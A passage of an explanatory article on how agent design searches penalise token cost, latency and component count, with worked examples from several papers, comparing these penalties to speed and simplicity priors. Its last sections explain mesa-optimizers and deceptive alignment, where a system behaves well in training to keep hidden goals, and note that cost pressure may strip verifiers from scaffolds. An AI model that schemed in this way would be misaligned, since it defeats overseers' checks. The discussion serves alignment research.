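# Token-cost and latency penalties in agent design search, compared with speed and simplicity priors

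## Searching automatically over agent designs

Agent design search uses a program to find good designs for AI agents. An agent is a computer program that calls a language model one or more times, passes text between the calls, and lets the model use tools such as a web search or a Python interpreter. Engineers wrote the first agents by hand, and many still do. A search program instead writes candidate agents, tries them on test questions and keeps the ones that do well. Some searches score a design only by how many questions it gets right. Others also reward designs that use fewer tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), take less time or have fewer parts.

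### The parts of an agent

The *executor* is the language model that does the work. The *scaffold* is everything around it: the roles, prompts, tools and order of calls. Some papers call the scaffold a "harness" or "workflow". A search usually holds the executor fixed and varies the scaffold.

Suppose someone uploads a spreadsheet and asks for the total of one column. The program calls the executor as a solver, with the question and the sheet, and the solver returns 190. The program then calls the same model as a checker, with a different prompt that contains the question, the sheet and the proposed answer. The checker writes a line of Python to add up the column, and the program runs it and gets 200. The program sends the objection back to the solver, which corrects its answer. The new answer passes the check, and the user sees 200. The figures come from an illustration in *Dynamic Harness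 Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2026), where a fixed scaffold with a reader and a solver returns 190 and a scaffold with a checking loop returns the right total.

A *verifier* is a step that checks work before the program accepts it. Verifiers include critics, which comment on a draft in words, and test runs, which execute generated code to see whether it works.

Verifiers add to the *token cost* of a run, which is the number or the price of the tokens that the executor reads and writes. *Efficient Agents* (2025) computes the price as input tokens times the input price plus output tokens times the output price, and notes that most providers charge much less for input. In the spreadsheet example, the program makes at least four calls where a bare solver would make one, and each call may have to reread the sheet.

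*Latency* is the time from receiving the task to returning the answer. It depends on the *critical path*, the slowest chain of steps that must run one after another, so using more tokens does not always add latency. A verifier cannot start until the solver has finished, so it adds its whole running time to the critical path. Running three verifiers in parallel on the same draft would roughly triple the tokens used for checking, but the user would wait only for the slowest one.

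Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the question. If the user had only asked for a number already in the sheet, one call would have been enough. Sagar and colleagues point out that a planner and a verifier may add only calls and delay to a lookup.

### One round of the search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) named this line of research in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* and introduced an early algorithm for it, Meta Agent Search. A "meta agent", which is a language model with a long prompt, writes each design as a Python function that takes in a task and returns an answer.

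1. *Propose.* The meta agent reads an archive of earlier designs with their scores. At the start the archive holds hand-made designs, among them one that simply asks the model to reason step by step and one in which a critic comments on each draft. The meta agent describes a new idea, writes it as code, and goes over the code twice to look for mistakes and for too close a likeness to what is already there.
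2. *Run.* The program runs the new design on validation questions, 128 of them in most of the subject areas that Hu and colleagues tried. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
3. *Score.* The score is the share of correct answers, or a similar measure of task success.
4. *Keep.* The design goes into the archive with its score, whether it did well or badly, and the next round begins.

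Hu and colleagues ran the search for 25 or 30 rounds, with GPT-4 as the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the executor. On a multilingual test of grade-school math, the best design the search found answered 53.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-made design.

Hu and colleagues selected designs by performance alone. Their framework allows an evaluation function to measure cost, latency and safety too, but they write of their own experiments that "We only consider one objective (i.e., performance)", and they leave the other objectives to future work. The published code gives an idea of how many calls a design can make when the search does not penalize them. In one design for graduate-level science questions, four experts each give an answer, the other three roles criticize each answer, the experts revise, and a final call makes the decision. This takes 21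 calls per question, 12 of them critiques. The best design for a set of visual puzzles can make up to 41. Its "Efficiency Expert" and "Simplicity Expert" judge the code that the agent writes to solve the puzzle, not the size of the agent. The starting archive already contained a critic, so these designs do not show that score-only search discovers checking by itself.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), introduced a few months later, organizes the same loop as a tree. It uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of attempts and spends more trials on branches that have done well. Every node is a complete scaffold, and the root is an almost empty template. In each round, the program picks a parent from among the template and the three best scaffolds so far, with some randomness so that weaker ones are sometimes chosen. A language model, separate from the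 executor, then makes a single change to the parent, such as adding a step or rewriting a prompt. It can draw on ready-made building blocks, such as a review-and-revise step, a vote among several answers and a test run for code. The program runs the changed scaffold five times on the validation questions, averages the scores, and records whether the change helped. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scaffolds have stopped changing.

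AFlow's objective is also the task score alone, although the paper discusses cost in some detail. AFlow reports that a small model in a good scaffold can beat GPT-4o on some tasks at 4.55% of its running cost, but this figure describes finished scaffolds. During the search, the program records the cost of every run next to its score, then ranks parent designs by score. The only restraint on size is a line in the prompt for the model that proposes changes, which says that "graph complexity should not exceed 10" without explaining what the 10 counts. The model may ignore this line, and large designs receive no score penalty.

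Searches that did penalize cost soon followed. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, complained that existing methods tended toward resource-intensive designs with dozens of model calls, and subtracted a multiple of the token cost from the score. Lu, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *MoFlow*, compare several of these systems. They count one objective each for AFlow and *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, and two for the supernet method, merged into a single number. Their own method treats cost and latency as separate objectives, among five in total.

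### The cost of searching and the cost of running

"Cost" can mean three different things here, and papers do not always say which.

The developer pays for the search itself once. A run of Meta Agent Search cost about $300, or about $500 on the visual puzzles, and most of the money went into testing candidate designs. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search at the recommended settings cost about $44. The finished design's token cost and latency recur with every task it handles.

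Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, treat the cost of searching for an agent design as fixed and the cost of running the agent as variable, and show that spending more on the first can reduce the second. They searched over a question-answering agent's prompts and worked examples for settings that were both accurate and short. With GPT-3.5 as the executor, this cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the extra searching after 1,350 tasks.

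El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, found that searches with no penalty for running cost produced agents that were on average more expensive to run than the hand-made agents they started from, and not reliably more accurate. They define the total cost of a design as C₀ + n·C₁, where C₀ is the cost of the search, n is the number of questions and C₁ is the cost of answering one. They ran searches in the style of Meta Agent Search on four benchmarks and calculated how large n must be before a correct answer from the searched agent costs less than one from the initial hand-made agents. On two benchmarks, this took about 15,000 questions with the most favorable of three search variants. On the other two, the searched agent never became cheaper per correct answer. The variant that showed the meta agent every earlier design, as in the original algorithm,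 produced the most expensive agents. Showing it only the hand-made designs made its agents cheaper and raised their average test score from 52.2 to 55.9.

Searching is harder to separate from running when a system builds a new scaffold for every question, as the one by Sagar and colleagues does. The developer trains a small model once to predict which scaffolds will work. For each question, the system then designs a scaffold in under a second and runs it, using roughly one to eight million tokens on the hardest document and assistant tasks. Sagar and colleagues report the resources used for training, design and running separately, and their reward penalizes the tokens and latency of the run.

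*Maestro* (2025) uses separate terms for the search budget, which limits how much experimenting the search may do, and for the tokens, latency and tool fees of running a design. A tight search budget may lead to a worse result because the program tries fewer candidates, but it does not make a design score higher for using fewer resources. A *cost penalty* on the finished design lowers its score as its token cost, latency or number of parts goes up, so it could favor one kind of agent over another.

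### Why a cost penalty might matter for alignment

These penalties are of interest for more than saving money because of an older argument about how neural networks come to have goals. Training a network is also a kind of search. It adjusts millions or billions of numbers and keeps the adjustments that improve a score. Training could produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. In *deceptive alignment*, or scheming, the system has other goals and behaves well in training to keep those goals or pursue them later.

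Good behavior in training is not evidence against scheming, because a scheming system and an honest one may earn the same score. Something other than the score must then determine which of them training produces. Two candidates are a *simplicity prior*, which favors programs with short descriptions, and a *speed prior*, which favors programs that need little computation. Pressure for speed might select against a schemer if it has to do extra thinking to work out whether it is in training and how to respond, though this argument is disputed.

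In agent design search, a penalty per token or per second resembles a speed prior, and a penalty per component resembles a simplicity prior. *Maestro* describes its penalties on the number of nodes and connections in a scaffold as a kind of "complexity priors". But the shared word does not show that the penalties and the priors do the same thing. A design search typically leaves the executor's weights unchanged, so any goals the model has carry over into every scaffold. Neither Hu and colleagues nor the AFlow experiments tested their agents for deception. Both measured task scores, and AFlow also measured cost in dollars.

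Does penalizing cost select among agent designs the way a speed or simplicity prior would select among programs? If so, does that imply anything about deceptive designs?

Even if the analogy with speed and simplicity priors fails, penalizing tokens and latency might lead the search to remove checking. A verifier is an obvious candidate for removal because it uses tokens, makes the user wait, and helps only when the first draft was wrong. Removing one can sometimes be harmless or even improve the design. During AFlow's search on grade-school mathematics, the proposer added a review step that rewrote finished answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. The best scaffold came from a different branch, even though the objective included no token or latency penalty. The absence of a verifier in a design found under such a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty removed it.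 Running the same search with and without the penalty and comparing the surviving designs would provide better evidence. Even a clear result would concern how well the agent's work is checked and would leave open whether the agent is deceptive.

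## How search objectives charge for tokens, latency and components

A search can account for a design's resource use in three ways. It can subtract a penalty for resource use from each design's score. It can look for the cheapest or fastest design that keeps accuracy above a minimum. Or it can keep every design that no other design beats on both accuracy and resource use, and let the people who deploy the agent choose among them.

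These methods can pick different designs from the same candidates. Suppose design A gets 70% of questions right at a cost of 1 unit per question, B gets 72% right at 2 units, and C gets 80% right at 3 units. If the score is accuracy minus λ points per unit of cost, C scores highest when λ is below 5 and A scores highest when λ is above 5. B never scores highest. Yet a search for the cheapest design that gets at least 71% right would choose B, and a search that keeps every design no other beats on both accuracy and cost would return all three.

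### Subtracting cost from the score

MaAS, the supernet method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a simple subtraction. It learns a probability distribution over scaffolds and draws a new scaffold for every question. A scaffold has up to four layers, and each layer holds one or more *operators*: ready-made steps such as a single round of step-by-step reasoning, a debate among several model calls, or a loop of tool use. A small controller network reads the question and decides how likely each operator is to appear in the next layer. Training tries to maximize

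E[U(G; q, a) − λ · C(G; q)]

where G is the scaffold, q the question and a its correct answer. U is task performance, C is token cost, and λ is the *penalty coefficient*, the number that sets how much performance one unit of cost is worth. E stands for the average over questions and over the scaffolds that the controller draws.

The program cannot calculate how a small change in the probabilities would affect this average, because the scaffolds contain calls to an outside language model. It estimates the effect by trial. For each question it draws four scaffolds, runs them all, and gives scaffold k the weight

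m_k = p_k / Σp − λ · C_k / ΣC

where p_k is the probability that scaffold k produces the right answer, and the sums run over all four. Training then raises the probability of the scaffolds with the larger weights. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01.

Suppose all four scaffolds answer correctly, at costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. Each has a quarter of the total success. Their shares of the total cost are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so at λ = 0.01 their weights are 0.249, 0.248, 0.247 and 0.246. The lowest-cost scaffold's weight is only about 1% higher than the highest-cost scaffold's. A wrong answer affects the weights far more. If the lowest-cost scaffold fails and the others succeed, its weight drops to −0.001, and the others get about 0.33 each.

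The update rule also differs from the stated objective because it uses shares of cost rather than absolute cost. Multiplying the cost of all four scaffolds by a thousand would make the objective's penalty a thousand times larger but leave the rule's weights unchanged. Training therefore favors a scaffold for having a lower cost than the others drawn for the same question, whatever its absolute cost.

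A 1% adjustment can still add up over many updates. Zhang and colleagues retrained MaAS without the cost term and compared the cost per question. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it was 1.38 thousandths of a dollar without the penalty and 1.01 with it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was 1.28 without and 0.86 with. The penalty therefore saved between a quarter and a third of the running cost. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on either benchmark, so there is no sign that the penalty reduced it, at least at these small values of λ. In a separate test on HumanEval, larger values made the scaffolds cheaper and somewhat less accurate.

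The penalty works best when the search can easily make a scaffold smaller. MaAS has an *early-exit operator* that stops construction when the controller draws it. On two easy questions that Zhang and colleagues examined, the probabilities of exiting at the second layer were 0.37 and 0.47. When they removed this operator but kept the penalty, the cost on HumanEval rose to 1.67, which was higher than the cost with only the penalty removed. On MATH, the cost without the operator was 1.04, which was lower than the cost without the penalty.

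MaAS's low cost is also due in large part to things other than the penalty. Running it on the whole MATH test cost $0.42, compared with $1.66 for the scaffold that AFlow found. Judging by the costs per question, MaAS would have cost a little over $0.60 without the penalty, so the penalty doesn't explain most of the difference from AFlow. One likely reason for the difference is that MaAS chooses a scaffold for each question, while AFlow uses the same one for all of them.

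The coefficient can vary. *AutoMaAS* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a base value by factors for the question's priority and the system's current load, so the same scaffold receives a larger penalty when the system is busy.

### Charging for use and charging for structure

Sagar and colleagues use a more detailed penalty in SHIFT, their system for designing a scaffold for each question. Its small predictive model, the "architect", learns to estimate a score that starts from

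R = 1.5u − 0.5 − P

where u is task success, from 0 to 1, and P is the sum of five charges. The program cuts R off at −1 and 1 and rescales it to a *utility* z = (R + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. Each charge is a quantity between 0 and 1 times a weight:

| Charge | What it counts | How it grows | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Tokens t used in the run | t / (t + reference amount) | 0.15 |
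| Latency | Seconds s from start to finish | s / (s + reference time) | 0.10 |
| Timeout | Whether the run timed out | 0 or 1 | 0.15 |
| Tools | Kinds of tool the scaffold grants | One sixth per kind, up to 1 | 0.10 |
| Agents | Agents beyond the first | One seventh per agent, up to 1 | 0.08 |

The weights add up to 0.58, so P cannot exceed 0.58. If the scaffold succeeds, u = 1 and R = 1 − P, which is at least 0.42, so z is at least (0.42 + 1)/2 = 0.71. If it fails, u = 0 and R = −0.5 − P, which is at most −0.5, so z is at most 0.25. Any success therefore scores higher than any failure, whatever the penalties.

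This guarantee assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. With partial credit, a scaffold with u = 0.7 and negligible penalties could reach R = 0.55 and beat a fully correct one with the maximum penalties. More importantly, the guarantee covers only single runs, and the architect has to predict a scaffold's utility before the outcome is known. Ignoring the cut-off, a scaffold with success probability p earns R = 1.5p − 0.5 − P on average. A penalty of 0.015 therefore offsets one percentage point of success probability, and the four penalties other than the timeout, which total at most 0.43, offset up to about 29 points. One extra agent adds a penalty of 0.08/7, or about 0.011, so it has to raise the chance of success by roughly three quarters of a percentage point to make up for it, before counting the penalties for its tokens and time.

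The architect can therefore choose a less accurate scaffold, and Sagar and colleagues report cases where that choice would have higher utility. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, scaffolds with four or more agents were 9 points more accurate than single agents, but they used 13 times as many tokens and their utility was 0.03 lower. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about financial documents, the larger scaffolds were 50 points more accurate and their utility was 0.27 higher, although they used 22 times as many tokens.

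The charges for tokens, latency and timeouts are based on use during the run, so the same scaffold can incur different charges on different questions. The charges for tools and agents are based on structure, and the program can calculate them from the design alone. An agent counts the same toward the agent charge however much it writes. The tool charge counts the kinds of tool that the scaffold grants, whether or not any agent calls them. Repeated calls don't raise the tool charge, though they add tokens and seconds. Tools that a benchmark requires, such as the file reader for OfficeQA, are exempt. The charges based on use can reach 0.40 in total, and those based on structure 0.18.

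The penalties on tokens and latency also level off. For GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, the reference amount is 300,000 tokens. The first 300,000 add 0.075 to P, and the next 300,000 add only 0.025. Once a scaffold uses millions of tokens, more of them add very little to P, whereas the MaAS objective penalizes every token equally. The reference amount ranges from 30,000 tokens for GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, to 1.5 million for OfficeQA, so a given number of tokens adds less to P on tasks that normally need many.

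Even with all these charges, SHIFT can choose very expensive designs. Sagar and colleagues tried several ways of getting a scaffold from the same trained architect. The table gives mean accuracy over six benchmarks, and token cost as a multiple of what the executor uses when it simply answers the question:

| Mode | How it picks a scaffold | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Makes the change that the architect thinks most likely, step by step | 79.8% | 120.2 |
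| Search | Runs a tree search and takes the end of the most-visited path | 79.9% | 84.3 |
| Value | Runs the same search and takes the candidate with the highest predicted utility | 74.5% | 27.7 |
| Value-greedy | Makes the single change that most raises predicted utility, until none does | 60.2% | 5.3 |

Although the penalty was the same in all four modes, token cost varied more than twentyfold. The search mode used about twice as many tokens as the strongest competing method, which reached 72.7% accuracy at a token cost of 40.8. A token penalty is therefore a poor predictor of how many tokens a search's designs will use or which components they will contain. For example, most of the scaffolds that SHIFT built at the end of training still contained critics.

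The value-greedy mode, which follows a penalized score one step at a time, got 10.6% of OfficeQA questions right, compared with 59.3% for the search mode. Sagar and colleagues explain that some agents and tools become useful only after something else is added later. The penalty for including them applies immediately, so a program that looks only one step ahead leaves them out.

### Latency and the critical path

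The token cost of a scaffold is a sum over its steps, C = Σc(o), where c(o) is the cost of step o. Latency counts only the steps on the critical path. If T is the latency and t(o) the running time of step o, then

T = the maximum, over all paths through the scaffold, of Σt(o) along the path

Suppose a solver takes 10 seconds to write a draft, three checkers then read it in parallel, taking 4, 5 and 8 seconds, and a last step takes 2 seconds to combine their comments. The user waits 10 + 8 + 2 = 20 seconds, although the five steps take 29 seconds in total. Removing the 5-second checker saves its tokens but no time. Removing the 8-second checker saves only 3 seconds, because the user must still wait for the 5-second one. The latency penalty for a step therefore depends on what runs in parallel with it. A search that penalizes only latency might keep all the parallel checkers, whereas a token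 penalty would remove some of them.

Real running times vary, which makes parallel steps a little slower than this example suggests. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, give the expected latency of two parallel steps as E[max(T₁, T₂)], the average of the larger time. This is at least as long as the slower step's average time, because the usually faster step sometimes finishes last. In a feedback loop, a solver and a checker run one after the other, so the latency is the sum of their times over all K rounds.

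The difference between sums and maxima also matters in training, because a search has to work out which steps made an answer slow. *TAMAS* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) presents LAMaS, which is built on the same kind of supernet as MaAS and penalizes each operator according to its place in the scaffold. It multiplies the latency penalty by w(o) = ℓ(o)/T, where ℓ(o) is the length in seconds of the longest path through the operator and T is the length of the critical path. An operator on the critical path has w = 1 and gets the full penalty. In the example above, the 5-second checker lies on a 17-second path and gets 17/20, or 85%, of the penalty, even though removing it would save no time. An operator gets a small penalty weight only if the longest path through it is short. The weighting still seems to help, since latency was 9 to 12% higher on the four benchmarks and accuracy about one point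 lower when Shi and colleagues penalized all operators equally.

Two papers describe LAMaS. The one now called *TAMAS* first appeared in January 2026 under another title. In July the same three researchers posted *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which has the same objective, reward and training method. Its GSM8K results match those in *TAMAS*, including the standard deviations. Both papers report the same set of experiments, so their agreement is not a replication.

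### Minimizing cost above an accuracy floor

LAMaS does not simply subtract latency from accuracy. Its objective is to minimize

E[λ_t · T + λ_c · C], subject to E[S] ≥ S₀

where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ_t and λ_c are the charges per second and per dollar. S₀ is the accuracy floor. Shi and colleagues first train the system with λ_t = 0 and use the accuracy of that version on validation questions as the floor. The floor applies to average accuracy, so the system may get some questions wrong that the slower version got right, provided that it makes up for them elsewhere.

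To enforce the floor, the program trains on the reward

R = λ_S · S/S₀ − λ_t · T − λ_c · C

and adjusts λ_S, the weight on accuracy, as it goes along. After each batch of questions it adds 0.01 × (1 − batch accuracy/S₀) to λ_S. When accuracy is below the floor, the weight on accuracy goes up and the charges on time and money matter less by comparison. When accuracy is above it, the weight comes down, and the search can cut more time.

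In practice this adjustment may be small. λ_S starts at 1 and changes after each batch of four questions, so four passes through HumanEval's 33 training questions give about 33 adjustments. Even if every answer were wrong, λ_S would only reach about 1.33, so on that benchmark the floor must work much like an additive penalty with a fixed coefficient. The larger GSM8K training set, with 264 questions, allows more adjustment, and the July paper describes accuracy there as hovering around the floor while latency falls.

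Latency accounts for most of the penalty. With λ_t = 0.005 and λ_c = 3, an average HumanEval run of 21 seconds is penalized 0.105 for latency and only 0.004 for its token cost of about $0.0013. Token cost still fell by 26% compared with the version trained at λ_t = 0, presumably because a faster scaffold also tends to make fewer calls.

Compared with that version, the full system cut latency by 19% to 41%, depending on the benchmark, and accuracy stayed within a quarter of a point. Shi and colleagues report much larger savings over MaAS. On GSM8K, LAMaS took 11.7 seconds per question and MaAS took 48.1. But LAMaS without the latency penalty took 15.8 seconds, so the penalty accounts for only a small part of that gap. Some of the rest probably comes from a controller that monitors the run and skips steps that haven't started, for example when the answers so far agree. Without the controller,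 latency was 17% to 21% higher.

On HumanEval, even a weak latency penalty reduced latency substantially: raising λ_t from 0 to 0.001 cut it from 35.6 to 23.5 seconds with no loss of accuracy. Raising λ_t to 0.05 cut latency to 11.3 seconds but lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 93.9%. It seems that the unpenalized scaffolds did a lot of work that didn't affect the answer, and that the search removed useful work only at the higher penalties.

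The floor's contribution is harder to determine. Shi and colleagues trained a version with a plain latency penalty and no floor. It was only 2 to 11% faster than the version with no latency penalty, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of professional knowledge, fell from 66.3% to 60.9%. However, this version also lacked the controller and the weighting by critical path, so the loss can't be attributed to the missing floor alone. Changing the floor tests its effect more directly. On HumanEval, raising it from 95% to 105% of the reference accuracy increased accuracy from 94.7% to 96.2% (two questions out of 131) and latency from 17.9 to 23.5 seconds.

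*Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) sets a stricter accuracy floor. Its system, LAWA, starts from an existing scaffold G₀ and minimizes latency subject to S(G) ≥ S(G₀), where S(G) is the accuracy of the edited scaffold G. LAWA can remove a step and connect the steps before it directly to the steps after it, or it can run two sequential steps in parallel. Neither edit can lengthen the critical path. A trained model predicts the accuracy of each edited scaffold, and LAWA discards any that are predicted to do worse than the original. The second edit is risky for verifiers, because a checker that runs in parallel with the solver no longer receives the draft it was meant to check, and the accuracy prediction is the only safeguard against this.

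*Optimize Once, Execute Fast* applied LAWA to scaffolds from four sources on seven benchmarks. It saved between 2.2 and 8.7 seconds per question, and average accuracy did not fall in any of the 28 cases. The largest savings came from scaffolds that chained all the available agents in random order, which leaves a lot to remove. On scaffolds from two methods that already prune agents or messages, LAWA saved 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

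The same experiments provide a rare outside test of LAMaS. With a different executor, LAMaS was the second-fastest of eleven methods on average, behind LAWA, but tenth in accuracy. On GSM8K it scored 92.1%, while AFlow, which does not penalize latency, scored 96.1%. LAMaS may still have met its own accuracy floor, which is its accuracy without the latency penalty, not the best competitor's accuracy. The results show that such a floor preserves only as much accuracy as the system had without the penalty.

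### When a limit and a penalty amount to the same thing

A limit can also apply to cost, with accuracy as the thing to maximize. Yang and Zhu work out such a case for a chain of agents that share a fixed budget of output tokens. In their model, the chance that an agent's output is acceptable rises with its length and then levels off, in proportion to 1 − e^(−βL), where L is the length in tokens and β sets how quickly the agent improves. The chain succeeds only if every agent does. The best allocation gives each agent

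L = (1/β) · log(1 + β/θ)

tokens, where θ is the same for all agents and is just large enough to keep the total within the budget. At this point every agent would gain equally from one more token, and θ measures that gain, as an increase in the logarithm of the chain's reliability. Economists call θ a *shadow price*. A designer who dropped the budget and charged θ for every token would arrive at the same lengths.

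In Yang and Zhu's numerical example, five agents share 12,000 tokens. The formula puts θ at about 0.00007 and gives about 4,200 tokens to the agent that improves most slowly and about 1,300 to the one that improves fastest. A tighter budget raises θ, which works like a penalty coefficient except that the budget determines its value, so no one has to choose it.

The equivalence between a cost limit and a cost penalty depends on a smooth trade-off with steadily diminishing returns. Agent design search usually compares separate designs, whose accuracies and costs need not lie on such a curve. In the example at the start of this section, design B is the best choice under a budget of 2 units, but no penalty per unit makes it the best choice. Replacing a limit with a penalty can therefore prevent the search from selecting some designs, perhaps including the one that best fits a given budget.

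### Keeping a frontier of designs

The third method looks for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that no other design dominates, so it doesn't require setting a penalty weight or a floor before the search. One design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reported a frontier of accuracy and cost for each of the two executors they tried, and several newer systems maintain a frontier as they search.

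MoFlow, by Lu and colleagues, searches with five objectives: accuracy, cost, latency, robustness to noisy input, and consistency across repeated runs. It grows a tree of partly built scaffolds and stores a set of achievable trade-offs at each node, where AFlow would store a single score. A user can later supply weights for the objectives, and the program looks up a suitable scaffold without searching again. Lu and colleagues reran the competing methods for each of eleven sets of weights, while MoFlow searched once without having seen any of them. MoFlow's average *hypervolume*, the volume of the space of possible outcomes that a method's designs dominate, was 10.9% above that of the best competitor. A variant that predicts results from earlier runs was 12.8% above the same competitor.

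MoFlow still uses penalty coefficients. It draws random weights in each round to decide which part of the tree to explore, and the user's weights serve as coefficients in the final choice. Because that choice maximizes a weighted sum, a design like B can be on the stored frontier and still not score highest under any weights.

A design on a frontier may also be cheaper only because it runs on a different model. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that can change the executor model as well as the design. On a set of reasoning puzzles about where people will look for an object, two of the four designs on the frontier were the same scaffold with different models. One got 86% of the 50 validation cases right, and the other got 84%, or one case fewer, for about a seventh of the cost. A search that holds the executor fixed would have to find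 its savings in the scaffold's steps and prompts.

Some systems track a Pareto frontier but also let the search draw on candidates outside it. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent writes new scaffolds and may build on any earlier one. The program keeps a frontier of accuracy against the amount of text the model has to read, mainly to choose which scaffolds go on to the final test. *MoMHa* (2026) scores candidates on safety as well as accuracy and token use. Its proposer sees all three scores for every earlier candidate, along with a single reward that combines them, and can also list the Pareto frontier.

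*ESCROW* (2026), which revises the skills of agents that handle cases under company policies, combines a frontier with a minimum standard. A new set of skills must first pass a gate, and then enters the frontier only if no existing set dominates it on accuracy and cost. The system removes any set that the new one dominates. Nothing in this procedure except a cap on the frontier's size discards an accurate design merely for being expensive. The cheapest design that passes the gate also stays, however much less accurate it is. Operators economize afterwards, when they choose from what *ESCROW* calls a "deployment menu", which might offer an expensive set of skills for high-value cases and a cheap one for bulk screening.

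## Speed and simplicity priors, and what they might do to deceptive cognition

A *prior* gives each hypothesis a weight before any evidence. If several programs reproduce the same data perfectly, only the prior determines their relative weights. Simplicity and speed priors come from the theory of prediction, where the task is to guess the next symbol of a sequence from the earlier ones. Alignment researchers later borrowed them to ask which system training would produce when two score equally high.

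### Two priors over programs

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the probability of a sequence on the length of the programs that print it on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. One way to picture this simplicity prior is to let coin tosses write the program. A particular program p, |p| bits long, turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), so every extra bit halves its weight. The weight of a sequence x is

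M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over all programs whose output starts with x. Running time doesn't appear in the formula. A program that runs for a billion years carries the same weight as an equally long one that finishes in a second. No algorithm can compute M exactly, which limits its practical use.

Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), defined a measure that includes time:

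Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that print x, of |p| + log t(p)

where t(p) is the number of steps that p takes. With logarithms to base 2, one extra bit of program costs as much as a doubling of the running time. Levin was interested in search. Trying candidate solutions in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor.

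*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) turned this measure into a prior by giving each program the weight 2^(−|p|)/t(p). An older speed prior penalizes length more heavily. Filan and colleagues show that it gives each program the weight 2^(−2|p|)/t(p), up to a constant factor. This older prior appeared in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), and *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) presented it as a new measure of simplicity.

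The factor of 2 in the exponent comes from the coin-tossing procedure that *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) uses to define the prior. The machine starts with an allowance of one step. Whenever it uses up its allowance, it tosses a coin. Heads doubles the allowance, and tails ends the run. The machine also tosses a coin to choose each new bit of the program, and each new bit halves the allowance. Each bit has a one-in-two chance of matching the one in a given program, and the machine needs one more heads to restore the halved allowance, so each bit divides that program's weight by four.

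Suppose two programs print the same sequence. *Short* is 20 bits long and finds the sequence by search in 2^25 steps, about 34 million. *Long* is 30 bits long and contains a rule that produces it in 2^10 steps, or 1,024.

| Prior | Weight of a program | Short | Long | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity prior | 2^(−length) | 2^(−20) | 2^(−30) | Short, by a factor of 1,024 |
| Speed prior from Kt | 2^(−length) / time | 2^(−45) | 2^(−40) | Long, by a factor of 32 |
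| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^(−2 × length) / time | 2^(−65) | 2^(−70) | Short, by a factor of 32 |

Schmidhuber's speed prior thus ranks one program above another even though it takes over 30,000 times as long, because it is ten bits shorter. Both speed priors mix speed with simplicity, and some mixture is unavoidable because weights of 1/t alone would add up to infinity. A machine can read up to t bits of program in t steps, so the number of programs that finish within t steps can grow exponentially with t.

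Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate that the sequences no program can print within t steps have a total probability at most proportional to 1/t. Such priors predict well if the source of the data is fast. Filan and colleagues proved that if some program can compute a sequence in polynomial time, the number of errors a predictor based on either speed prior makes on it grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length.

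### Length and time penalties on learned optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to make mesa-optimizers more likely, because a search procedure can be a compact way to encode complicated behavior. For example, a general path-finding algorithm takes fewer bits than a list of every turn through one long maze. A strong enough preference for short programs could therefore produce a general maze solver, even if training used only one maze.

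A penalty on running time should instead discourage search, since following a stored list of turns is faster than searching for a path. Training would do the searching in advance and leave the network with rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative.

Hubinger and colleagues also call a time penalty "a double-edged sword", because if a mesa-optimizer does arise, time pressure could give it the wrong goal. Working out how each action serves the training objective takes more computation than following a *proxy*, a nearby goal that usually leads to the same actions. In their analogy with evolution, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much slower than just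 trying to avoid pain. A penalty on description length could also favor the wrong goal, because many more goals match the training objective only on the training data than match it everywhere, and some of those imperfect matches will probably be simpler.

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer with such a goal *pseudo-aligned*. It need not be deceptive. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans floors well in training but later vacuums the soil out of a potted plant. It hides nothing and has no plan about its training. A time penalty could therefore make scheming less likely while making a slightly wrong goal more likely.

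### The simplicity argument for deceptive alignment

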